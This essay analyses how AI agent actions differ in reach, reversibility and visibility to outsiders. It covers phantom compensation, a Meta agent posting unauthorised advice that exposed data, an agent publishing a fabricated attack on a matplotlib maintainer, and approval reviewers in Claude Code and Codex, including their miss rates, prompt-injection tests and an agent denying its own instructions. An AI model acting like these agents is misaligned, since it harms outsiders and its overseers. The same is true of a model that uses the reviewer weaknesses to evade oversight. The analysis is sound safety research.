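Someone who has seen an action may do something in response, and undoing the action doesn't undo the response. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, call this phantom compensation. Their example is an offer to a supplier:

1. The agent sends the offer. Call this effect *e*.
2. The supplier sees *e* and acts on it, perhaps by buying materials. Call the supplier's action *x*.
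3. The agent withdraws the offer. This works, and *e* no longer has any force.
4. *x* remains, and the supplier still has the materials.

None of the agent's tool calls failed. Its log contains an offer and a successful withdrawal, so anyone checking only the log would conclude that the agent had cleaned up properly. The log doesn't contain *x* because the supplier took that action. Exact restoration also requires that no outsider has acted on the changed state, and that condition wasn't met here.

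Trofimov and Novikov contrast this with a problem inside the agent's own work. Suppose one branch of a task reserves a meeting room, another sends invitations naming that room, and the agent then cancels the reservation. The invitations are now wrong. Because the agent's software sent them, it could have recorded that they depended on the reservation and held them until the booking was final, but it has no such control over the supplier.

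Trofimov and Novikov conclude that the only general protection is to control in advance whether and when outsiders can see an effect. For example, the software could keep an offer as a draft until the rest of the task is settled. They compared six existing systems for running agents and found that none controls outsiders' reactions. The standard labels for tools in the Model Context Protocol can't express this kind of control either.

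The conclusion follows from the paper's definitions, but the paper leaves formal proofs to later work. It concerns what an agent can guarantee when the outsider may do anything. Weaker measures often help in practice. An offer marked "subject to approval until Friday" gives the supplier a reason to wait, and if the withdrawal comes quickly, the supplier may be able to return the materials. The principal could also pay for them. These measures all depend on the supplier being reasonable and on someone finding out about *x*.

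Some tasks also make it impossible to wait. An agent negotiating a price has to make an offer to learn how the other side will react, before it knows whether the offer will stand.

An incident at Meta in March 2026 resembled the first two steps. According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, an engineer used an internal agent to analyse a technical question from the company's forum, and the agent posted an answer without authorisation. A second employee followed its advice. For nearly two hours, employees without permission could access systems holding sensitive company and user data, and deleting the forum post would not have ended that access.

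Meta said that nobody had misused user data. A company spokesperson, quoted in a report in the AI Incident Database, said that the agent had only answered a question and that the engineer could have avoided the problem by knowing better or making other checks. That may be a fair account of who was at fault, but the agent's answer led to the exposure, so a guard that treats answering a question as harmless would miss the next such case.

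### An agent's public attack on a developer

In February 2026, an AI agent published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. The agent used the name MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, open-source software for running agents on personal computers. It had proposed a change to matplotlib's code, and Shambaugh had closed the request because the project requires a person to be involved in each contribution.

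Shambaugh (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reports that the agent then looked through his past contributions, searched the web for personal information, and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and included some invented details. Willison (2026), in a link post with the same title, notes that the agent also replied to the closed request with a link to the article. The agent's aim seems to have been publicity. In a second post, it listed the lessons it had learned, including that blog posts "create permanent documentation of bad behavior".

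The agent's operator came forward anonymously later that month. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he said he hadn't asked for the post or read it before publication. Nobody can confirm this, though Shambaugh finds it more likely than not. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's files but not Shambaugh. Its instructions prohibited leaking private information but didn't require approval before publishing.

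The operator apologised, and by March the agent was no longer running. That prevented further posts but couldn't change the minds of people who had read the first one. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog. This is an informal count by the person attacked, but it suggests many readers never saw his side.

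The clearest evidence about deletion comes from the news coverage. Ars Technica, a technology news site, ran an article about the attack that contained fabricated quotations attributed to Shambaugh. It took the article down, as 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reported, and admitted that an AI tool had produced the quotations. The article was no longer available at its original address, but an archived copy stayed online.

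The removal also misled some readers. Ars Technica said the story hadn't met its standards, and they took this to mean the attack itself hadn't happened as described. Shambaugh asked the site to restore the full text and explain exactly what was wrong with it. He also asked GitHub, which hosts matplotlib's code, to leave the agent's account up as a public record. In both cases, the person harmed wanted the material to be public, presumably because deleting it would also have removed the evidence.

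The lasting harm to Shambaugh seems to have been modest. He called the post defamatory in February, but in a March interview he said he didn't consider it libellous and that it hadn't bothered him personally (transcript in Weiss, 2026, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*). He was more worried about other people reading it and forming the wrong opinion. He was also unusually well placed to respond. The agent identified itself as an AI on its website, he already understood the software, and he could spend hours writing a reply the same day.

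### When exposure reduces harm

Publicity also helped people discover and correct what had gone wrong. The operator said he wasn't reading the agent's posts, so he missed this one, but Shambaugh saw it. The agent's GitHub activity was also public, which let Shambaugh reconstruct its schedule. He found that it had published the attack 8 hours into a continuous 59-hour run, which is good evidence that no person was steering it throughout. The invented quotations were discovered because the person they were attributed to could read them.

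Suppose the agent had instead emailed the same accusations to a company where Shambaugh was applying for a job. Far fewer people would have read them, but he might never have found out, and nobody would have corrected them.

Mistakes that nobody sees can also do more damage the longer they last. If an agent misconfigures the test server and no one notices for a month, the team may have a month of unreliable test results and may have based some decisions on them.

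A simple model helps to show when exposure raises risk and when it lowers it. Suppose *n* people a day see the mistake, and each has a probability *p* of recognising and reporting it. Removing it takes another *d* days after the first report. Each viewing does harm *h*, and each day the mistake remains in place does harm *c*. The expected total is

harm = *h*(1/*p* + *nd*) + *c*(1/(*np*) + *d*)

The first bracket is the expected number of viewings, and the second is the expected number of days. On average it takes 1/*p* viewings to get a report, which takes 1/(*np*) days, and another *nd* people see the mistake while it is waiting for removal. With *p* at 0.1 and *d* at 1, the results are:

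| Mistake | 1 viewer a day | 10 viewers a day |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong server setting (*h* = 0, *c* = 1) | 11 | 2 |
| False accusation (*h* = 1, *c* = 0) | 11 | 20 |

More viewers make the server setting much less harmful, because someone reports it sooner and viewing it harms nobody, but they make the accusation more harmful. If a mistake does both kinds of harm, extra viewers reduce the total harm until *n* reaches √(*c*/(*pdh*)) and increase it after that. Faster removal raises this limit. If removal were instant, extra viewers would do no additional harm even for the accusation, since a report would take ten viewings on average regardless of the number of viewers.

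Real viewers differ in ways the model leaves out. If an agent publishes a password, one thief can do all the damage and won't report it. A persuasive falsehood also lowers *p*, because many viewers won't recognise it as false. A public report may also attract more viewers. Shambaugh's reply corrected the story for many people, but it also led to the news coverage that contained the invented quotations.

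Insiders can provide much of the benefit. A colleague who reviews a draft of the accusation can spot the mistake before anyone else reads it. Exposure to outsiders helps most when the principal isn't looking, or when only an outsider would recognise the error, as with the quotations.

Detection helps only if someone can fix the problem. Ars Technica had editors, a reputation to protect and more than 1,300 readers commenting on its statement, and it withdrew the article quickly. The agent's operator was anonymous and left the agent running for six days after the attack appeared. Shambaugh said in the March interview that tracing the operator would have required subpoenas to GitHub and then Google. For people in his position, Shi and DiFranzo suggest that an agent's record should provide the action that involved them, the authority claimed for it, the organisation responsible, and a way to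 get it corrected.

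## Whether the three properties are really separate

The attack on Shambaugh was public, it harmed someone other than the agent's operator, and deleting the post wouldn't have undone the harm. When an action's effects are wide, lasting and visible, it is hard to tell whether these are three properties or one described in three ways. One way to test this is to look for actions that have only some of the properties.

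### The eight combinations

Treating each property as a yes-or-no question gives eight combinations. In the table, an action is local if it affects only what belongs to the principal. It is reversible if the principal can restore the files, settings or objects that the action changed, even if people remember the change. It is seen if a third party observes it or its result within a day. Letters mark the five examples used throughout.

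| Reach | Can the principal undo it? | Do outsiders see it? | Example | Easy to fill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Yes | No | Edit a source file under version control (A) | Yes |
| Local | Yes | Yes | Turn on a smart light in the user's front window | Yes |
| Local | No | No | Delete the only copy of the user's research notes (B) | Yes |
| Local | No | Yes | Delete the only copy of the notes while a client watches the user's shared screen | No |
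| Wide | Yes | No | Change a setting on a shared test server (D) | Yes |
| Wide | Yes | Yes | Post a false accusation on a public issue tracker (C) | Yes |
| Wide | No | No | Delete a company's only archive of old customer contracts | No |
| Wide | No | Yes | Delete a company's live customer database (E) | Yes |

C counts as wide because the issue tracker belongs to someone else. Customers see E when they can no longer log in.

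The shared-screen example is contrived because it needs a witness whom the action doesn't affect. Outsiders seldom watch things that don't concern them, so the actions they see probably often affect them too.

The archive example works only until someone notices the loss. When a customer disputes an old contract, someone will look for the contract and find the archive gone, and the action then belongs in the same row as E. Whether anyone has seen an action depends on how long ago it happened, especially if the damage is wide and permanent.

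The reversibility of a message can change independently of whether anyone has seen it. *From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2024), a study of what AI agents might do on people's phones, mentions messaging apps that let the sender retract a message within a short period, such as two minutes. If the recipient reads the message after 30 seconds, the sender can still retract it for another 90 seconds. If the recipient is asleep, the sender loses the chance to retract it after two minutes, even though nobody has seen it.

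### Distinct properties can still be correlated

Two properties are logically distinct if an action can have either one without the other. They are uncorrelated if knowing whether an action has one doesn't help predict whether it has the other. The table shows that the properties are distinct, but one example per row doesn't show how common each combination is.

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions. Ninety are reversible and unseen by outsiders, eight are irreversible and seen, one is reversible and seen, and one is irreversible and unseen. Someone who knew only which actions were reversible could correctly guess whether outsiders had seen them in 98 of the 100 cases. But a guard that checked only the irreversible actions would miss the reversible one that outsiders saw, which might be a false accusation.

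No one knows how strongly the three properties are correlated in real agents' work, and the correlation would be hard to measure. Zhang, Schoop and colleagues held workshops with 12 experts and arrived at ten categories for the effects of an action taken on a phone, including impact on other users, reversibility and the after-effects of undoing an action. Pairs of trained annotators then labelled recorded actions. They agreed on reversibility only 55.5% of the time and on impact on other users 77.9% of the time, but on the overall level of impact 95.0% of the time.

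The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because most of the actions came from two datasets in which annotators rated over 90% of actions as having minimal impact. Reversibility also had five possible answers, while the overall level had three. Still, labels this inconsistent would probably make any real correlation between the properties look weaker than it is.

### Whether everything outsiders see is irreversible

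The table left people's memories out of its definition of reversibility, and someone could object that this is the only reason C counts as reversible. The objection can be set out as an argument:

1. What observers remember is part of the state of the world.
2. An action is reversible only if someone can restore the whole state.
3. Nobody can reset an observer's memory.
4. Therefore, every action that outsiders have seen is irreversible.

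The conclusion follows, so the argument depends on its premises.

Whoever builds the model chooses whether to include memories in the state. Klassen and colleagues note that reward functions in reinforcement learning normally depend on the environment and not on anyone's beliefs. Research on recovery from computer failures offers some support for treating outside effects as permanent. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, represents everything outside the system as a single process that can't roll back. Its examples are a printer, which can't unprint a character, and a cash machine, which can't recover the money it has paid out.

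This is a simplifying assumption of the model, though, not a finding about observers. In the model, the outside process has no memory, and a printed page is irreversible whether or not anyone reads it.

The premise about restoring the whole state is too strict. Taken literally, it makes almost every action irreversible, including ones nobody sees, because even a private file edit may leave a line in a log. Recovery researchers use a weaker standard. Elnozahy and colleagues allow a system to restart in a state that never occurred, as long as it could have occurred and is consistent with what was already visible outside the system. Lowell, Chandra and Chen (2000), in *Exploring Failure Transparency and the Limits of Generic Recovery*, similarly judge recovery by the output the user sees, and tolerate repeated output because users can probably overlook it.

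By a looser standard of this kind, switching off the light in the window undoes switching it on, even though a neighbour remembers it, but deleting the accusation doesn't undo posting it if a reader now distrusts the person it names. Someone has to decide which memories matter, and the argument depends on all of them mattering.

The premise about resetting memories is false for some machines. Lowell and colleagues point out that undoing a sent message can involve rolling back the recipient's state, which is difficult but possible when the recipient is a program. If an agent's message reaches only a test server, an administrator may be able to remove the message and whatever the server stored in response by restoring an earlier snapshot. Lowell and colleagues treat the effects of visible output on a human user as impossible to undo.

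People can't forget on request, but a correction might remove the harmful influence of what they read. Psychologists often test this with a fictional news report. For example, participants read that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused a warehouse fire, and some later read that this was wrong. According to *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, a correction typically makes people rely less on the false information, but they often still rely on it more than people who never read it.

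Experiments in *Belief Echoes* found that negative political information continued to affect attitudes even when people fully believed an immediate correction. For impressions of individual people, which are closer to the accusation in C, *Did he or didn't he?* reports that some studies found a lasting influence and others did not. This may be because a retracted claim keeps its influence only when it fits with other things people have read about the person. A correction may therefore repair some reputations fairly well, but it can't be relied on to do so.

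Knowledge can also be restored without changing anyone's memory. In an example from Klassen and colleagues, someone secretly changes your password, so you no longer know how to get into your account. If they change it back before you try to log in, what you remember is correct again.

The argument therefore establishes only that some of the actions outsiders see are irreversible in a way that matters.

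### What happens if visibility counts as irreversibility

Accepting the full argument would put nearly every message that someone reads in the most severe class. The five-class scheme by Waghmare and Sufi is an example of what might happen, because it already assigns any deliberate disclosure to R4, the irreversible class. Of the 203 tools they labelled as having some effect, 115 (57%) are in R4. In the sample Sufi reviewed, the draft labels put 34 of 150 tools in R4, while Sufi put 65 of the 148 rated tools there. Different assumptions about outside observation were one of the reasons for the changes.

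A class this large doesn't help distinguish between actions. It would contain a thank-you note to a customer, a leaked password and a leaked medical diagnosis. The note is harmless, and the owner can change the password, but the patient can't change the diagnosis. If agents needed approval for every action in this class, an agent that answers customers' emails would need approval for every reply.

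If beliefs were instead left out of the state and visibility were not recorded separately, a guard would treat the accusation as fully undone once the page was gone. It would also miss phantom compensation, in which an outsider's response to an action remains after the agent withdraws the action.

Waghmare and Sufi compromise by classing deliberate disclosure as R4, but if an action merely triggers a notification, they class it by how recoverable the change itself is. Under this rule, moving a meeting would be recoverable even if the calendar emails all the guests, while emailing the same guests the new time would be R4. They acknowledge that the boundary between deliberate disclosure and a triggered notification needs clearer guidance.

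Published figures on irreversible actions can merge reversibility with third-party visibility. When Anthropic reported that only 0.8% of agents' tool calls appeared irreversible, its example was sending an email to a customer. A sent email is hard to undo because someone else has received it, even if it destroyed nothing. The 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 calls in the sample, but the total doesn't distinguish messages like this from deletions that no outsider saw. A company worried about either lost files or leaks would need separate counts.

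The percentage also depends on the mix of work. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and tasks with many repeated steps, such as file edits, count for more because the sample is of calls rather than tasks. An agent that mostly writes to customers would presumably have a much higher share of irreversible calls under Anthropic's description.

Risk scores from the same study don't follow irreversibility closely. Claude rated individual calls from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the ratings across groups of similar calls. Sending meeting reminders averaged 1.7, although the sender generally can't take a reminder back. Retrieving and displaying patients' medical records averaged 4.4, although displaying a record doesn't change it. The scores are rough and some calls may have been simulated, but the results suggest that what a message discloses matters more than whether the sender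 can recall it.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, study agents whose users change their instructions partway through a task. They class a sent email as compensable rather than irreversible, because the agent can send a correction. Their examples of irreversible actions are a settled payment and the deletion of unique data with no backup.

They also model the agent's beliefs separately from the state of the world, but they don't do the same for the recipient's beliefs. Software can always roll back the agent's beliefs by cutting its context, the text the agent is working from, to an earlier point. A correction is good enough if the result is acceptable under the user's new instructions, so the user could be satisfied with it even if the recipient isn't.

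That is a reasonable classification for estimating how hard it is to change course. If a user moves an event to Friday after the agent has announced it for Thursday, a second email largely solves the problem, but it doesn't help much if the agent has emailed the guest list to a stranger. The agent used the same tool in both cases.

### Whether locality is only the size of the harm

Another argument for using fewer properties is that wide effects matter only because they harm more people. Reach would then be a rough proxy for the amount of harm, and anyone with a good estimate of the harm could ignore reach.

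This is largely right if "local" means that an action changes few things, because once someone knows how bad the consequences are, the number of changed files or screens adds little.

Locality is separate from reversibility if "local" means that the action affects only what the principal owns. Suppose an agent working for a user deletes a document that will take two hours to rewrite. The loss is the same size whether the document belongs to the user or to a colleague, but the user can accept that risk only for their own document. Reducing the loss to ten minutes wouldn't give the user the right to accept it on the colleague's behalf.

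A total also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. If 10,000 customers each lose one minute, together they lose about 167 hours, roughly as much as one researcher losing a month of work. Many people would consider the researcher's loss worse, while others would object more to imposing on 10,000 strangers. Both judgments depend on who bears the loss.

A single figure for expected harm could include consent and distribution, but calculating it would require knowing whose property the action affects. Ownership would still be a separate input, even if the final score didn't show it.

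### Whether wide effects always get noticed

When an action affects many people, at least one of them will often notice, but this depends on how likely each person is to notice. If each of 10,000 people independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of noticing a mistake, at least one of them almost certainly will. If each has a 1 in 100,000 chance, the probability that anyone notices falls to about 10%.

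The chances that each affected person will notice an action often aren't independent, however. If an agent deletes a company's contract archive, having more customers doesn't make the deletion more visible, because none of them can look inside the archive. The same is true of a backup that stops running or a security log that an agent erases. These can affect everyone who relies on a service without changing anything they see until something else goes wrong.

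People may also observe an effect without recognising it. A customer whose invoice is one cent too high sees the wrong total but has no reason to question it. An expert in workshops held by Zhang, Schoop and colleagues had accidentally changed the difficulty setting in a language-learning app. She didn't notice immediately, although the change had a lasting effect on how she learned. It affected only her, but an agent could make the same kind of mistake in a setting that thousands of people share.

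The number of people affected is therefore weak evidence about whether anyone will report a mistake. Whether those people can see the mistake and would recognize it as one matters more.

### Properties beyond these three

Trofimov and Novikov argue that no single scale from reversible to irreversible can describe how a tool behaves. They study whether the outside effects of a multi-step task stay consistent when calls fail, repeat or overlap, and identify five relevant dimensions.

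| Dimension | What it concerns | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotence | Whether repeating a call has any further effect | The agent gets no confirmation, tries again and pays an invoice twice |
| Invertibility | Whether another call can undo the effect | The agent cancels a trip but can't get a refund for the flight |
| Timing and control of outside effects | When an effect leaves the system, and whether the software can hold it back | A job offer goes out before the company has approved it |
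| Determinism | Whether the same call always has the same effect | A repeated call to a tool that uses a language model produces a different result |
| Commutativity | Whether the order of two calls matters | Two agents publish incompatible versions of the same document |

Trofimov and Novikov support the claim with two examples. Adding 1 to a counter commutes with other additions, because the total is the same in any order, but it isn't idempotent, because doing it twice adds 2. Deleting a record is idempotent, because a second deletion changes nothing, but it doesn't commute with recreating the record. If a colleague recreates it, the record exists at the end only if the deletion came first.

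These examples show that idempotence and commutativity are separate from each other, but not that either is separate from reversibility. Adding 1 to a counter is reversible but not idempotent, deleting a record with no backup is idempotent but not reversible, and adding to a printed page is neither. Reversible actions also don't always commute. If two agents set the same option to different values, each can restore the old value, but the order in which they act determines which value remains.

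The distinctions also matter for what can go wrong. In an earlier example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent sends invitations naming a meeting room and then cancels the reservation. They say the harm would arise even if the invitations were reversible, because it comes from relying on a reservation that wasn't final. With the conflicting documents, being able to undo one allows a repair afterwards, while publishing changes that commute avoids the conflict.

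The five dimensions include invertibility, which is close to reversibility, and control over when effects leave the system, which is close to visibility, so the list supports treating reversibility and visibility as separate. Ownership isn't one of the five, presumably because Trofimov and Novikov are concerned with consistency and not with who may accept a loss. Commutativity is a property of pairs of actions and may depend on the current state, so a label on a single action can't fully capture it. Locality, reversibility and visibility may be distinct and still leave out other relevant properties.

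### When the distinctions are worth keeping

Reversibility and visibility need separate labels when someone wants to know what a recovery procedure will achieve. One label could record that the user can delete a post within a minute, and another that 200 subscribers will already have received it by email. Separate labels are less useful for a secret that nobody can change, such as a diagnosis, because the harm is the disclosure itself.

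Locality needs its own label to show whose permission the agent needs. The label should name the owners of whatever the action affects, because a count of changed files or a score for the size of the harm would leave them out. Reach and visibility should also stay separate in estimates of how long a mistake will last, because thousands of people may depend on something that none of them can see.

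If the properties usually occur together, one combined label might be good enough for a rough count of risky calls across a large sample. It would work less well for deciding about a particular call, because the properties may not occur together in that one.

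## How deployed agents decide which actions need approval

Deployed agents have to decide whether each action needs approval, usually within a second or two. As far as their documentation shows, none scores locality, reversibility and third-party visibility separately and then combines the scores. Each starts with one or two of these properties and considers the others later, if at all.

### Claude Code's written instruction

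The model behind Claude Code receives a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that comes before the user's messages. One passage covers risky actions, and its wording is public only through third-party transcriptions. In *Claude Code CLI System Prompt*, a copy from a version running Sonnet 4.6, the agent has to consider the "reversibility and blast radius" of its actions. *Executing Actions with Care*, on another site, traces the same passage to a function in the program's source code. The two copies agree, so the wording is probably accurate for early 2026, but Anthropic may have changed it since.

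Under this instruction, the agent can freely take actions that are both local and reversible, such as editing files or running tests. It should check with the user before anything that is hard to reverse, affects shared systems or is otherwise risky. The examples fall into three groups:

- destructive operations, such as deleting files, dropping database tables or overwriting uncommitted changes
- operations that are hard to reverse, such as removing installed packages or altering the automated steps that test and release code
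- actions that other people can see or that affect shared state, such as pushing code, commenting on an issue, sending a message or posting to an outside service.

All three properties appear here, although the last group combines visibility with reach. An action needs approval if it fails on any one of them, so the agent should ask before deleting the only copy of the research notes (example B) and before posting the accusation (example C). It doesn't have to decide which action is worse, as it would on a risk ladder.

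The instruction's reason for asking is that a pause does little harm compared with lost work or an unintended message. This reasoning omits the effect of repeated questions on the user's attention. The instruction also limits each approval to what the user approved, so permission for one push doesn't cover the next.

Nothing in the software enforces the passage, so it works only if the model judges the action correctly and does as instructed. The model may also receive other instructions. Milco's *Proceed Without Asking* quotes a later one that describes the user as absent. It has the agent go ahead with reversible actions that follow from the request, and stop only for destructive actions or changes of scope that the user has to decide. It doesn't mention actions that other people can see, so an agent relying on that instruction alone might post a public comment because the comment can be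 deleted.

This is one user's report, and Milco couldn't determine which settings trigger the instruction. But Milco found the text by searching the program file, which is better evidence than the agent's own answer. On a work account, the agent denied having any such instruction. Milco, who was in fact watching the session, added a counter-instruction telling the agent that it may not proceed just because an action is reversible.

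### Auto mode: project files first, then a reviewing model

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the user. Users had been accepting 93% of approval prompts. Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August 2026. According to its current documentation, interactive terminal sessions start in auto mode on every plan, except in organisations with special settings for health data.

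Anthropic describes three tiers:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run immediately. So do actions that the user's own settings allow.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder run without review.
3. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

For an action that can change something, the first test is locality in the technical sense. Reversibility is part of the reason project edits can skip review. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, in addition to any version control the user has. Anthropic notes that these copies cover only file changes and can't restore a remote database or undo a deployment, so permissions have to cover remote database changes and deployments.

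Auto mode suspends broad rules that users wrote earlier to pre-approve shell commands, because the first tier would otherwise let almost anything through. It keeps narrow rules, such as permission to run a project's tests. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule pre-approving some shell commands by June 2026. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, for example, which is nearly the same as allowing any command.

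The reviewer works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons through the case only if the first flags the action. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of most calls. This prevents the agent from persuading the reviewer to approve an action, and keeps instructions hidden in a web page from reaching the reviewer. But the reviewer also can't tell whether the agent found a job's ID number in a search or made it up.

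Anthropic's original defaults had more than twenty block rules in four groups:

- **Destroy or exfiltrate:** causing irreversible loss, or sending internal data outside.
- **Degrade security:** turning off logs, for example, or changing the agent's own permissions.
- **Cross trust boundaries:** running code from an unknown source, or searching for passwords and access keys.
- **Bypass review or affect others:** skipping safeguards on shared systems, or changing jobs and resources that the agent didn't create.

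The first group combines irreversible loss with disclosure to outsiders, and the last covers locality in the sense of ownership. The other two groups don't match any of the three properties. For example, turning off a log may be local, easy to reverse and invisible to outsiders, but it makes later damage harder to detect.

### How the rules have changed

The list of blocked actions in Anthropic's documentation is now much longer, but more permissive in one respect. The original rules stopped the agent from pushing changes straight to a project's main branch. The current ones allow a push to any branch of the repository the agent is working in, unless the branch's name suggests that pushing to it publishes or deploys something. The reviewer still checks what the push contains, and blocks force-pushes, which overwrite the history on the shared server.

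Other rules now depend on the circumstances of an action as well as its wording. Before a command that might discard uncommitted work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and tells the reviewer. The agent also can't irreversibly destroy files that existed before the session, or run a forced deletion whose target is a variable that the reviewer can't resolve. Another rule covers comments that are commands to other software. For example, posting "/deploy" on a proposed change could change a live website.

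Visibility depends on what the reviewer treats as external. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the reviewer initially trusts only the working folder and the servers already linked to that repository. An organisation can describe its other trusted servers, storage and web domains in ordinary prose. Anthropic also designed the reviewer to check whether a push will go somewhere public, but it treats a repository as private unless the address, the name or something else it can read indicates otherwise. In sessions where Claude Code sends the review requests itself, the reviewer doesn't receive the result of a command that looks up the repository's status, so it might treat a public repository with an uninformative name as private.

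The rules have an order of precedence:

1. Hard denials block an action whatever the user has said.
2. Soft denials block it unless something below overrides them.
3. Exceptions in the settings override soft denials.
4. A direct and specific request from the user overrides any soft denials that remain.

The only built-in hard denial covers sending data outside. By default, a user can authorise the agent to destroy something, but to send data outside they have to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. This may be because users can often accept losing their own files, while leaked data may belong to customers or colleagues.

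### How well auto mode works

When Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees' agents, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, or about 40. The reviewer also missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to go beyond what the user authorised. The quick first stage alone missed only 6.6% of those cases but wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls, so Anthropic accepted more missed actions in exchange for far fewer interruptions.

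The 17% is imprecise because it is based on only 52 cases. Even if they were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out anything that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that a force-push or deletion was dangerous but mistook something the user had said for permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) hasn't asked for a force-push. A better estimate of reach or reversibility wouldn't have helped in these cases.

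Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The current rules are stricter about what counts as consent. The user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" is not enough unless the user also names the branch. An approval normally covers one action.

In the experiment where 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous command, auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Those commands were chosen to be clearly dangerous, so the result doesn't show how well the reviewer handles ambiguous consent.

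Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The comparison is suggestive, but users chose their own modes, and people who approve actions manually may be doing riskier work.

### Codex: the sandbox boundary first

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies on locality even more heavily. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent can normally read files, edit them and run commands inside its workspace (the current folder and some temporary ones). The operating system enforces this limit, and the agent needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. In November, Bolin (2026) described the same kinds of file and network limits in *Inside the Codex sandbox*, so they remain the basis of the design.

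Reversibility affects the boundary before the agent acts. When Codex starts in a folder under version control, it recommends letting the agent edit files there; otherwise, it recommends read-only access. It also protects the version control system's records in the workspace from changes, presumably so that the agent can't damage the history needed to undo its edits. Codex bases these precautions on the folder and doesn't check whether each edit or deletion could be undone.

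When the agent wants to cross the boundary, the request goes to the user by default. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese version of its permissions guide, recommends this setting for most tasks. Users can instead switch on automatic review, in which a second agent assesses the request. The outcome depends on its risk grade:

| Risk grade | What happens |
|---|---|
| Low or medium | The action can proceed if the policy allows it |
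| High | The action needs sufficient authorisation from the user, and no rule may forbid it |
| Critical | The reviewer denies it |

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that grades actions by risk, but only at the sandbox boundary. The user's authorisation matters mainly for actions graded "high". The reviewer tries to stop the agent from sending private data to untrusted destinations, searching for passwords, doing lasting damage to security, and taking destructive actions that may be irreversible. Disclosure and permanent loss therefore contribute to the same grade.

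The Codex reviewer receives more of the session than Anthropic's does, including the agent's messages to the user and relevant tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts, so it has a better chance of finding where a job ID came from, but a hostile web page also has more chances to influence it. When Anthropic gave its reviewer the agent's messages and tool results, the reviewer performed worse on Anthropic's overreach cases.

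*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's internal use. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and were never reviewed. An automatic reviewer assessed the other 720, approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. OpenAI labels these figures illustrative, and the proportions depend on the work and on how the user sets up the sandbox.

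The reviewer correctly denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. It missed 9.7%, compared with 17% for Anthropic's reviewer, but Anthropic's cases came from real sessions, and synthetic cases may be easier to recognise.

The reviewer also denied 99.3% of synthetic attacks in which hidden instructions told the agent to run hostile code, reveal secrets or upload data. The figure fell to 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say that the additional misses were mostly actions the reviewer did not consider serious enough to deny, and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed. Even so, the reviewer was more lenient about destruction than about disclosure.

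None of these percentages measures harm done inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn that an agent hiding its intentions could act entirely inside the sandbox, where the reviewer would never see its actions. They also report that testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands.

### Magentic-UI: reversibility first

Magentic-UI, a research prototype that Microsoft released in 2025 for agents that browse the web alongside a user, starts with reversibility. It classifies each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Actions need approval if their type is always irreversible and don't if it is never irreversible, while a model judges each case of the "maybe" type.

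The middle group matters a lot in a web browser, where the same type of action, such as a click, can open a menu or submit a payment. When Sufi reviewed the labels on agents' tools, fixed labels were also least reliable for the intermediate cases. Having a model consider the page and the task makes sense in these cases, although the model can be wrong too.

Reversibility alone isn't enough to classify public actions. An author can delete a post, but people may already have read it, and it's unclear from the three groups whether such a post counts as reversible.

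### Labels in the Model Context Protocol

Claude Code and Codex can also use tools made by other companies, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A server offers the tools, and a host, the application the user works in, passes the agent's calls to it. The server can label each tool with four yes-or-no hints, which a post on the Model Context Protocol blog explains:

| Hint | Question | Answer if the label is missing | Possible use |
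|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Does the tool leave everything unchanged? | No | Skip the approval prompt if yes |
| Destructive | If it makes changes, might it destroy something rather than only add to it? | Yes | Show a warning if yes |
| Idempotent | Can the agent safely repeat the same call? | No | Try again after a failure if yes |
| Open-world | Does the tool deal with outside people or systems? | Yes | Be suspicious of what it returns if yes |

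These defaults are cautious. An unlabeled tool is treated as one that may destroy things, may do further harm if repeated, and interacts with the outside world.

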